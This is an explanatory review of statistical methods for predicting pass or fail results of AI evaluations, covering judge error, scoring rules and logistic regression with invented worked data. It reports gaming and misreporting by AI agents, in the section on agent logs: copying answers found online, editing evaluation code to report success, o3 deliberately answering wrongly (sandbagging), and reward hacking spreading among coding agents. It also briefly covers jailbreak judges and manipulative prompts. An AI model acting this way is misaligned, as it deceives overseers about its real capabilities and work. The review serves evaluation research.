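# Predicting pass or fail results of AI evaluations from model and setup features

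## Outcomes, features and the unit of analysis

An evaluation of an AI model is a test under controlled conditions, and many evaluations have two possible outcomes. For example, a coding agent's patch passes or fails the hidden tests, or an email assistant leaks a confidential document or keeps it private. Capability evaluations measure what an AI model can do, and safety evaluations measure how often it does something its developers or users do not want, but both can record each outcome as a one or a zero. Statisticians who work on such records try to predict the outcomes from features such as the AI model's developer, the tools it had, the wording of its instructions and the difficulty of the task. A statistical model is the equation or algorithm that turns those features into a probability.

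One reason to predict results is that evaluations can be expensive. A single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, as Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators also want to know which conditions bring out a behaviour, and a fitted statistical model can estimate the effect of changing one line in a prompt.

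### One row per run

The analysis starts from a table with one row per run, which is one attempt by one AI model at one task under one setup. Each row holds the outcome and the features. Model features describe the AI model, such as its developer, release date, capability score or reasoning effort. Setup features describe the test conditions, such as the tools available, a notice that humans will review the work, or the scaffold (the software around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act). Task features include subject and difficulty. The event is the outcome that the evaluator codes as 1. It is success in a capability test and the unwanted behaviour in a safety test, so a high average is desirable only in a capability test.

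*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, from the Stanford group AIMS, describes a forecasting contest whose data format follows this pattern. The data has separate columns for scaffold, scaffold version and reasoning effort, and it lists three separate outcomes when a system attempted a task three times.

Published results often lack columns describing the evaluation setup. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an AI model with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The two evaluators had used different software. A statistical model can estimate the 15-point gap as a setup effect only if the data include a column for the software; otherwise the two scores appear to contradict each other.

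### Three aims

An analyst can use the same table to predict unseen results, to estimate a feature's effect, or to compare AI models fairly. These aims need different evidence, and a statistical model that works well for one may be useless for another.

For prediction the test is simple to state: the probabilities have to be close to the truth on runs that played no part in the fitting. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard decomposition to show why this differs from explanation. The expected squared error for a new case is the sum of three terms:

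error = Var(*Y*) + bias² + Var(*f̂*)

Var(*Y*) is the randomness of the outcome, which no analyst can remove. Bias comes from using an equation of the wrong form, and Var(*f̂*) comes from estimating that equation on a limited sample. An analyst who wants to explain the outcome mainly tries to reduce bias, while one who wants to predict it tries to reduce the sum of all three terms and will accept some bias if a simpler equation varies much less from sample to sample. Shmueli shows that the "wrong" statistical model can predict better than the correct one for this reason.

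*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) uses regressions to predict the benchmark results of openly released language models from their size, architecture and training-data mix. On all 12 benchmarks, the regression with every feature predicted results more accurately than one with only the scale features. This is good evidence that the extra features help predict results. It is much weaker evidence that a developer who changed the data mix would get the predicted score, because developers who choose different mixes also differ in other ways.

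Estimating a feature's effect is a causal question about how the failure rate would change if an evaluator altered that feature and left the rest alone. Biostatisticians Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) argue in *On the uses and abuses of regression models* that analysts too often fit a regression first and look for a question afterwards. They warn against what Westreich and Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy", which is reading every coefficient in one regression table as a causal effect. Suppose a regression includes both reasoning effort and a capability score. If more effort raises the capability score, holding the score fixed removes that part of effort's effect, so the coefficient for effort no longer measures the whole effect. Random assignment is the best protection. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) drew the values of 12 setup features independently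 at random for each run, so that no feature was systematically correlated with another.

A fair comparison of AI models requires similar conditions and a decision about what to rank the models on. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but be indistinguishable in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

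Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied about 30,000 runs from public agent benchmarks and computed reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems (one AI model with one scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of AI models across scaffolds. A buyer choosing a finished product can therefore trust the rankings of complete systems, but a researcher will find it harder to tell which AI model is better.

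How much the scaffold matters relative to the AI model is less settled than some of the literature suggests, and depends heavily on which AI models are compared. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, where six leading AI models lay within 4.9 percentage points of one another under a common scaffold, while a change of scaffold alone moved Claude Opus 4.5 by 9.5 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models on 54 benchmarks and found that the spread between AI models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. The two results are compatible because Shi and colleagues included small, cheap AI models alongside the strongest ones, while the SWE-bench Pro figures cover only the leaders.

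### Probability, odds and log-odds

Most statistical models for binary outcomes use a scale other than probability, such as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one event for every four non-events, and log-odds of ln 0.25 = −1.39. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)) converts log-odds *L* back to a probability.

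Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so an equation that adds up effects on that scale can produce impossible values. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 at a probability of one half, and any sum of effects converts back to a valid probability. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that moves from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, although they range from 1 to 17 percentage points. For rare behaviours the odds scale is usually more sensible, since going from 1% to 5% is a far bigger change in an AI model's conduct than going from 50% to 54%. Readers planning for actual incidents will still want the probabilities.

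### An invented data set

The following data set is invented, and its round numbers make the arithmetic easy to check. An evaluator runs a safety test on 30 AI models. Each faces the same task under four setups, which combine an oversight notice (yes or no) with access to tools (yes or no), and each makes 10 attempts per setup. That gives 30 × 4 × 10 = 1,200 runs. A run counts as a failure, coded 1, if the AI model takes a forbidden action. A few rows might look like this:

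| AI model (invented) | Developer | Oversight notice | Tools | Attempt | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M01 | A | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| M01 | A | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| M01 | A | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| M02 | B | no | no | 1 | 0 |

All 60 failures come from six AI models, each of which fails 10 of its 40 runs. The other 24 models never fail.

| Group of runs (invented data) | Runs | Failures | Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
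|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 60 | 5.0% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| With the notice | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 0.034 | −3.37 |
| Without the notice | 600 | 40 | 6.7% | 0.071 | −2.64 |
| Six AI models that fail | 240 | 60 | 25.0% | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| Other 24 AI models | 960 | 0 | 0% | 0 | minus infinity |

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 AI models in 11 test environments. In many pairings of a model with an environment, they saw no unsanctioned behaviour, even after they had reworked the environments to elicit it.

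### Features that vary within and between AI models

In the invented data, every AI model has 20 runs with the oversight notice and 20 without, so the two conditions can be compared within each model, with the same weights, developer and training. Among the six AI models that fail, failures fall from 40 in 120 runs without the notice to 20 in 120 with it. The 24 that never fail provide little information about the size of the notice's effect, but they do not harm the comparison. More runs per AI model would make the estimate of the effect more precise.

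A model feature works differently, because it has the same value in all 40 rows of an AI model. Suppose a feature, such as whether the developer has released the weights, splits the 30 AI models into two groups of 15, and five of the six failing AI models land in one group. Counting rows gives 50 failures in 600 runs against 10 in 600. If the 1,200 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. Counting AI models gives 5 out of 15 against 1 out of 15, and a random split of the 30 into halves puts at least five of the six on the same side about 17% of the time. Running each AI model 400 times would estimate its failure rate more precisely but would not change the 17%. However many rows the table has, it contains only 30 distinct cases for a model feature, so the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that the rows are worth)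 is far below 1,200.

Published data sets also have many responses from few AI models, and the imbalance is often more extreme. OpenEval, the repository behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 AI models, and some of its benchmarks cover as few as 11 models. Järviniemi and colleagues grouped their 23 AI models into four capability levels, with five or six in each. They are more confident in their estimates of how setup features affect individual AI models than in their findings on capability trends or differences between AI models, and their study design justifies this.

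In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule, and varied what they saw of their teammates' work. One accepted cheat in the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one AI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. These are large and convincing effects within individual AI models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. Because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, those 84 runs amount to a single case on whether the developer explains the result. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

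In the extreme case, a study tests only one AI model. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 prompts to GPT-5.3 Instant through the chat website and through the programming interface, with web search on and off, and ran each prompt three times in each of the four setups. The 4,812 responses were enough to establish that search lowered accuracy, but more responses from the same model could not have shown whether the drop is smaller for newer or larger models.

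Some columns can be model features or setup features, depending on the study. Reasoning effort is a model feature when each AI model has one setting, but an evaluator who runs the same AI model at low and high effort can compare the two within it, as with a notice. A scaffold can be a setup feature, but its effect is hard to separate from the developer's when each developer's models use a different one. Shi and colleagues ran every AI model with one common scaffold and with its developer's own (Codex for the GPT models, Claude Code for the Claude models and Gemini CLI for the Gemini models). Their data allow a clean comparison of the two scaffolds within each AI model, but directly comparing Codex with Claude Code also compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

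Even a well-measured setup effect strictly applies only to the AI models in the data. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant filler to a scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. When effects vary that much, the number of AI models again limits how well we can predict the effect on a new one. The number of scaffolds imposes a similar limit. Hardy and colleagues studied leaderboard benchmarks, most of which had only two scaffolds, and calculated that adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of AI-model rankings by at most about 0.10.

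### What averages discard

Many evaluators publish only an average. In the invented data, the average failure rate is 5%, and the failures are concentrated in six of the 30 AI models. The average would also be 5% if each of the 30 had failed twice. Evaluators would need to look closely at the six AI models in the first case, and at the test or something all 30 have in common in the second. One average per AI model would distinguish the two cases, but it would hide the difference that the notice makes.

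Averages over tasks and repeats lose information too. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of AI models scored roughly 83%. On one, which uses small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Encarnación and colleagues found that three identical attempts produced different answers for up to 21% of prompts, which matters a good deal if the answer is a refusal. Luettgau and colleagues point out that averaging over repeats before the analysis removes the variation between them and tends to produce overconfident estimates that generalize poorly to new data.

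If all 10 runs in a cell share the same features, "3 failures in 10" contains everything that a logistic regression on those features would use from the 10 separate rows. "30%" alone does not, because it doesn't distinguish 3 in 10 from 300 in 1,000, which is much more evidence. A summary also loses information when it combines rows whose features differ.

Sometimes only average scores are available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to place AI models and benchmarks on a common scale, because many of the intended benchmarks lacked row-level results. This allowed it to cover more benchmarks, but the paper acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the results, even though the models' answers would be the same.

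## How a pass or a failure is recorded

An evaluator has to turn each transcript into a one or a zero before analysing the results. That means choosing a cut-off, a way to combine repeated attempts, and a grader, which may be a set of unit tests, a person or another AI model. These choices change the failure rate and can also change how much a feature appears to matter.

### Thresholds

Many binary outcomes begin as a score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past an AI model's safeguards), people graded responses from 1 to 5, and any grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. Partial compliance with caveats (a 3) was therefore recorded the same way as full compliance (a 5).

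The choice of cut-off can determine whether a feature appears to have an effect. In an invented example, people grade 100 responses with an oversight notice and 100 without. Without the notice, 10 responses get a 3 and another 10 get a 4 or 5. With it, only 2 get a 3, but 10 still get a 4 or 5. If scores of 3 or more count as failures, the notice seems to help, because the failure rate is 20% without it and 12% with it. If only scores of 4 or more count, the rate is 10% in both conditions. Both results are correct because the notice reduces partial compliance but doesn't change full compliance. An analyst who has only the pass or fail results from one cut-off can't discover this. Analysts can detect such differences by keeping the original scores and repeating the analysis at neighbouring cut-offs.

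### Several attempts, one outcome

Evaluators often run a task several times and record one result. If each attempt produces the event with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one event in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a behaviour appears in each attempt with probability *p* = 0.1, the probability that it appears at least once in *k* = 10 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. A majority rule makes rare behaviours less likely to be recorded. This behaviour would appear in at least six of the ten attempts in only about one set in 7,000.

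The choice of rule also changes the apparent effect of a feature. The table below shows the results of three rules for the six AI models that fail in the invented data set, assuming that all six have the same failure rates and that attempts are independent.

| Outcome recorded (invented data) | Without the notice | With the notice | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in a single attempt | 33% | 17% | 0.40 |
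| At least one failure in 10 attempts | 98% | 84% | 0.09 |
| At least six failures in 10 attempts | 7.7% | 0.24% | 0.03 |

The percentages make the notice look like a modest help under the "at least one" rule and an almost complete fix under the majority rule, even though the AI models' behaviour is identical in all three rows. Combining the attempts also reduces the table from 1,200 rows to 120.

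The right rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on the question. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while a company that automates customer service needs its agent to succeed every time. In the second case, evaluators report pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent passes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. Eight passes in ten runs give 56/252 = 0.22 for *k* = 5. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but this method overestimates on average because the observed rate is noisy.

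These formulas can be very inaccurate when success rates differ between tasks. If an AI model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its success rate is 10%, and it will still solve only 10% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each.

### What lies behind the result in agent logs

Even a plain pass in a single run can mean several things. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of agent logs from public benchmarks and checked the patterns they found against reports by evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

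Some agents passed by taking shortcuts. Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's data set online and copied the answers, agents in hacking exercises found the solutions on blogs, and coding agents looked up the future fix in a project's version history. Other agents edited the evaluation code so it reported success.

Some failures had little to do with ability. A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on METR's HCAST tasks by 16%, and graders often counted a refusal as an inability to do the task. In other documented cases, models underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In one, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly.

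The most detailed evidence concerns τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and follows a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used AI judges to screen the logs before checking each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, average pass^5 across 13 AI models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The screening covered only runs marked as failures, so it could find faults that lower scores but not faults that raise them. The true correction may therefore be smaller.

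Faulty tasks give a statistical model rows whose outcome no feature can change. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are impossible to pass, and two AI models pass 40% and 80% of the others. Their overall scores are 20% and 40%, so the impossible tasks reduce the odds ratio between the two AI models from 6 to 2.7. Shortcuts and refusals can do more harm, because they are often related to a feature. If web access lets agents look up answers, the coefficient for web access partly measures cheating. If one developer's AI models refuse hacking tasks, the coefficient for that developer partly measures its safety policy. An evaluator who records refusals and shortcuts in their own columns can separate these effects later. Kirgis and colleagues also advise counting each behaviour separately among passes and failures, since a shortcut attempted only in failed runs has not inflated the score.

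### Judge error

When no unit test can settle the outcome, evaluators usually ask another AI model to judge the transcript. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true events that the judge records as events, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-events that it records as non-events. If the true rate is *p*,

observed rate = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

The table compares two conditions of a hypothetical safety test scored by a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The true failure rate is 1% in the first condition, and some feature has doubled it to 2% in the second.

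| Per 10,000 runs | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 200 |
| True failures that the judge flags | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless runs that the judge flags | 198 | 196 |
| All flagged runs | 288 (2.88%) | 376 (3.76%) |
| Share of flagged runs that are real | 31% | 48% |

The judge nearly triples the measured failure rate in the first condition, and most of what it flags is harmless. A true doubling appears as a ratio of 3.76/2.88 = 1.31. The difference in percentage points is much less distorted, at 0.88 instead of 1. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that a judge that is equally accurate in both conditions multiplies any difference in rates by Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's *J*), here 0.88. Ratios are distorted more because both conditions contain about 200 false alarms.

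For rare failures, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the ratio only from 1.31 to 1.33, while a specificity of 99.8% would raise it to 1.82. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rates below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), about 17% for the judge in the example, and understates rates above it.

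Real judges can be much less accurate than this one. The evaluator behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe. It also flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous, partly because its designers had tuned it to miss as few hazardous ones as possible. With those error rates, true hazardous-response rates of 1% and 2% would be measured as about 38.4% and 38.8%. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, and systems are graded relative to a fixed reference instead.

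False alarms also accumulate under the "at least one" rule. If its errors are independent, a judge with 98% specificity will flag at least one of ten harmless responses 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that samples many responses until a judge flags one. The attack ranked strongest in one comparison, but weakest after a correction for false alarms.

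### When judge error depends on a feature

Comparing systems under the same judge removes the problem only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. If the judge's accuracy varies with a feature, that feature can appear to change the failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% with or without an oversight notice, but the notice leads the AI model to discuss the rules at length. The judge sometimes mistakes this discussion for a violation, so its specificity falls from 98% to 96%, while its sensitivity stays at 90%. The observed failure rate is then 2.88% without the notice and 4.86% with it. With 2,000 runs in each condition, the gap is more than three standard errors, and a regression would show the notice increasing failures by about 70%.

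The same mechanism can make a real effect appear reversed. In Schultzberg's example, a change to a product raises its true pass rate by 2 points to 65%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the old version. If the judge is 3 points less sensitive on the new version's outputs, the measured improvement shrinks to 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points and then loses 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The observed change is therefore −0.25 points, and adding tasks makes this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

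Real judges can also rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two AI models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09, close to guessing, on Gemma's.

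Run length may also affect whether judges recognise a success. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of true successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. They caution that length alone may not be the cause. Even so, any feature that lengthens runs, such as reasoning effort, could appear to reduce success under judges like these. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its evaluator's error rates separately for each AI model and subject area, so readers can check for this kind of problem.

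### Corrections and their costs

Every dependable way to correct AI judges' scores needs some human labels. Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute. Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote makes a judge more accurate on cases it usually gets right and less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Scores need correcting even when a judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw scores produced false positives even at "substantial agreement", and it sets a minimum of 15 human labels for the correction.

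The classic correction, due to Rogan and Gladen, solves the formula for the observed rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the worked case this gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01, which is correct. But the analyst has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and when failures are rare, a small error in specificity changes the result greatly. An estimate of 97.5% instead of 98% gives a corrected rate of 0.43%, and an estimate of 97% gives a negative one. Estimating specificity to within half a point takes about 3,000 human-labelled harmless runs. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the confidence interval below 10 points in width, but that level of precision would be useless for a 1% failure rate.

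Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's rate on all runs and subtracts the average gap between judge and human on the labelled ones, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the two error rates. If the judge's rate is 2.88% overall and 1.88 points above the human rate in the labelled sample, the estimate is 1%. A refinement, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge, so that a useless judge gets almost none and the estimate relies on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ is the most efficient choice for binary outcomes when people label a simple random sample.

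An evaluator can improve the estimate further by choosing which runs people label. Ameur and colleagues recommend a randomised audit that samples more heavily from runs whose outcome is uncertain and weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the worked case, about 30% of the labels would go to flagged runs, which make up under 3% of all runs. The variance formulas in these papers give the following standard errors for the worked case, assuming the judge has scored a very large number of runs.

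| Use of 1,000 human labels (true rate 1%) | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, ignoring the judge | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.51 |
| PPI | 0.45 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |
| Randomised audit favouring flagged runs | 0.14 |

Even at 98% specificity, two of the corrections are worse here than ignoring the judge altogether. The audit is clearly the best use of the labels. Its figure is somewhat optimistic in practice, because the roughly 700 unflagged runs would usually include at most one missed failure, and a single one would shift the estimate considerably. Labelling only flagged runs takes less work and shows what share of them are real failures, but it doesn't show how many failures the judge missed.

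The papers differ on which correction is safer because they consider different changes between the labelled runs and the rest. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the true rate differs between the two but the judge's error rates do not, a case in which PPI can be biased. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the error rates did differ, and applying one set to both AI models moved the estimate from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33 points in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, and PPI++ found the right direction but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points. An evaluator can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample of runs from every AI model and setup under comparison, but must then pay for labels in each.

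Human labels also contain errors. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty τ-Bench tasks with one that a team at Amazon had made independently, and the lists matched on 41 of the 50 tasks.

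## Logistic regression and what its coefficients mean

Logistic regression is the usual way to relate the outcome of each run, coded as one or zero, to the features. It adds up the effects of the features on the log-odds scale. The model is simple to fit, but people often misread how large an effect its coefficients imply and whether that effect is causal.

### Why a straight line fails

The simplest equation would start from a base rate and add a fixed number of percentage points for each feature. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, can fit such an equation to the invented data. The table shows the result with one effect for the oversight notice and one for being one of the six AI models that fail.

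| Group of runs (invented data) | Observed failure rate | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI models that fail, without the notice | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Six AI models that fail, with the notice | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Other 24 AI models, without the notice | 0% | 1.7% |
| Other 24 AI models, with the notice | 0% | −1.7% |

The last prediction is a negative probability. The equation also gives the notice the same 3.3-point effect in every AI model, although the notice lowers the rate by 16.7 points in the six AI models and the rate is already zero in the rest. A straight line causes much less error when all the rates lie between roughly 20% and 80%.

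Logistic regression puts the sum on the log-odds scale instead:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is the value of a feature and each β is a coefficient estimated from the data. Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product, so raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of the event by e^β₁, which is called the odds ratio.

In the invented data, let *x* be 1 for runs without the notice and 0 for runs with it. The odds of failure are 40/560 = 0.0714 without the notice and 20/580 = 0.0345 with it. Removing the notice therefore multiplies the odds by 2.07, and the coefficient is ln 2.07 = 0.73. Coding *x* the other way round gives an odds ratio of 0.48 for adding the notice, which is the same result.

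### Fitting by maximum likelihood

To choose the coefficients, software looks for the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Each run contributes the probability that the equation assigned to what happened, which is *p* for an event and 1 − *p* for a non-event. Multiplying these over all runs gives the likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

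There is usually no formula for the best coefficients, so the software starts with a guess and improves it in steps. The starting guess rarely matters, because any local maximum of a logistic regression's log-likelihood is also its global maximum. With a single yes-or-no feature, the coefficients can be calculated directly, because the fitted probabilities equal the observed rates in the two groups, here 6.7% and 3.3%.

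The log-likelihood also measures how much a feature helps. An equation that gives every run in the invented data a 5% chance of failure has a log-likelihood of −238.2. Adding the notice as a feature raises it to −234.6. If the notice had no effect and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gain that large less than 1% of the time. Also assuming independence, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.6. But runs of the same AI model are not independent, so these figures are provisional. Separately, if a group has no events, its best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity, so the search for a maximum never converges.

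### Intercepts, categories and interactions

The intercept, β₀, is the log-odds of the event when every feature equals zero. In the invented data it is ln(20/580) = −3.37, the log-odds of failure with the notice present. If release year were included as a plain number, the intercept would describe an AI model released in the year 0, so analysts usually subtract the average from such features first.

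A feature with several categories, such as developer, enters the model as a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each category except a reference. Each coefficient compares a developer with the reference developer. Choosing a different reference changes all these coefficients but not the predicted probabilities. Some analysts code a yes-or-no feature as −1 and +1, so a change from "no" to "yes" is a step of two units.

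An, Song and colleagues (2026) used this coding in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, an experiment on manipulative prompts. They combined two system prompts, one asking for accuracy and one for keeping the user satisfied, with four manipulative styles that could each be on or off. They tested the resulting 32 prompts on six AI models with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. In one style, called reality denial, the user demands that the AI model treat the user's account of the facts as correct. For GPT-5, this style had a coefficient of 2.34 in predicting whether the model yielded to a wrong answer. Switching the style from off to on is a step of two units, so the odds ratio is e^4.69, or about 109, rather than the 10 obtained by taking the exponential of the coefficient alone.

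An interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on another. The analyst adds a column that multiplies the two features together. Take a variant of the invented data in which failures also depend on tools:

| Variant of the invented data | Without the notice | With the notice | Odds ratio for removing the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 30 of 300 | 12 of 300 | 2.67 |
| Without tools | 10 of 300 | 8 of 300 | 1.26 |

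The fitted equation is

log-odds = −3.60 + 0.23 × (no notice) + 0.42 × (tools) + 0.75 × (no notice and tools)

The coefficient of 0.23 now gives the effect of removing the notice only for runs without tools. Reading it as the overall effect would lead someone to conclude that the notice hardly matters. The exponential of the interaction coefficient, 0.75, is 2.12, which is the ratio of the two odds ratios. Its confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6.8. This includes 1, so the data are compatible with no interaction, even though they were enough to detect the average effect of the notice. The standard error of the interaction is about twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes around four times as many runs.

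Ignoring a strong interaction can hide an effect. In An and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial has an average odds ratio of only 1.2 for yielding to the user. But it multiplies the odds of yielding by about 3.6 when the system prompt asks for accuracy, and by about 0.4 when the prompt asks for a satisfied user. The effects also varied between AI models. Orders to obey without argument roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than halved them for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

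An experimenter who changes one feature at a time from a fixed baseline cannot detect interactions between features. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a study of agents that overstep their instructions, tested features from two baselines and found that their effects depended on the baseline.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. An equation without interaction terms assumes that each feature's odds ratio is constant, which means that its effect in percentage points varies with the starting rate. *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, by Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd, explains why interaction terms can't be read the same way as in linear regression. The notice can have a larger effect in percentage points when the agent has tools without having a larger effect on the odds, so an analyst who reports an interaction has to name the scale.

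### Odds ratios and percentage points

Doubling the odds nearly doubles a probability of 4.8%, to 9.1%, but raises a probability of 50% by only a third, to 67%. An odds ratio is therefore close to the ratio of probabilities (the risk ratio) when events are rare, but it can be far larger when they are common. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, an agent misbehaved in 79.7% of runs when the environment immediately blocked its bad tool calls and in 93.5% when feedback was weak. Misbehaviour was only 1.17 times as frequent with weak feedback, but the odds ratio is 3.7.

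Medical researchers have dealt with this confusion for decades. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) warn that odds ratios can substantially overstate risk ratios when an outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases. In their sample, 24 trials reported an odds ratio for a yes-or-no primary outcome, and in five of these it differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

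Odds ratios have a second, less obvious property, which the invented data show clearly.

| Invented data | Without the notice | With the notice | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 AI models | 6.7% | 3.3% | 2.07 | 2.0 | 3.3 points |
| Six AI models that fail | 33.3% | 16.7% | 2.50 | 2.0 | 16.7 points |
| Other 24 AI models | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined | 0 points |

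A regression that gives each AI model its own intercept produces the odds ratio of 2.50, and a regression on the notice alone produces 2.07. Confounding does not cause this gap, because every AI model has equally many runs with and without the notice. The overall difference of 3.3 points is exactly the average of the differences for individual AI models, which are 16.7 points for six and zero for the other 24. The odds ratio lacks this averaging property, so statisticians call it non-collapsible.

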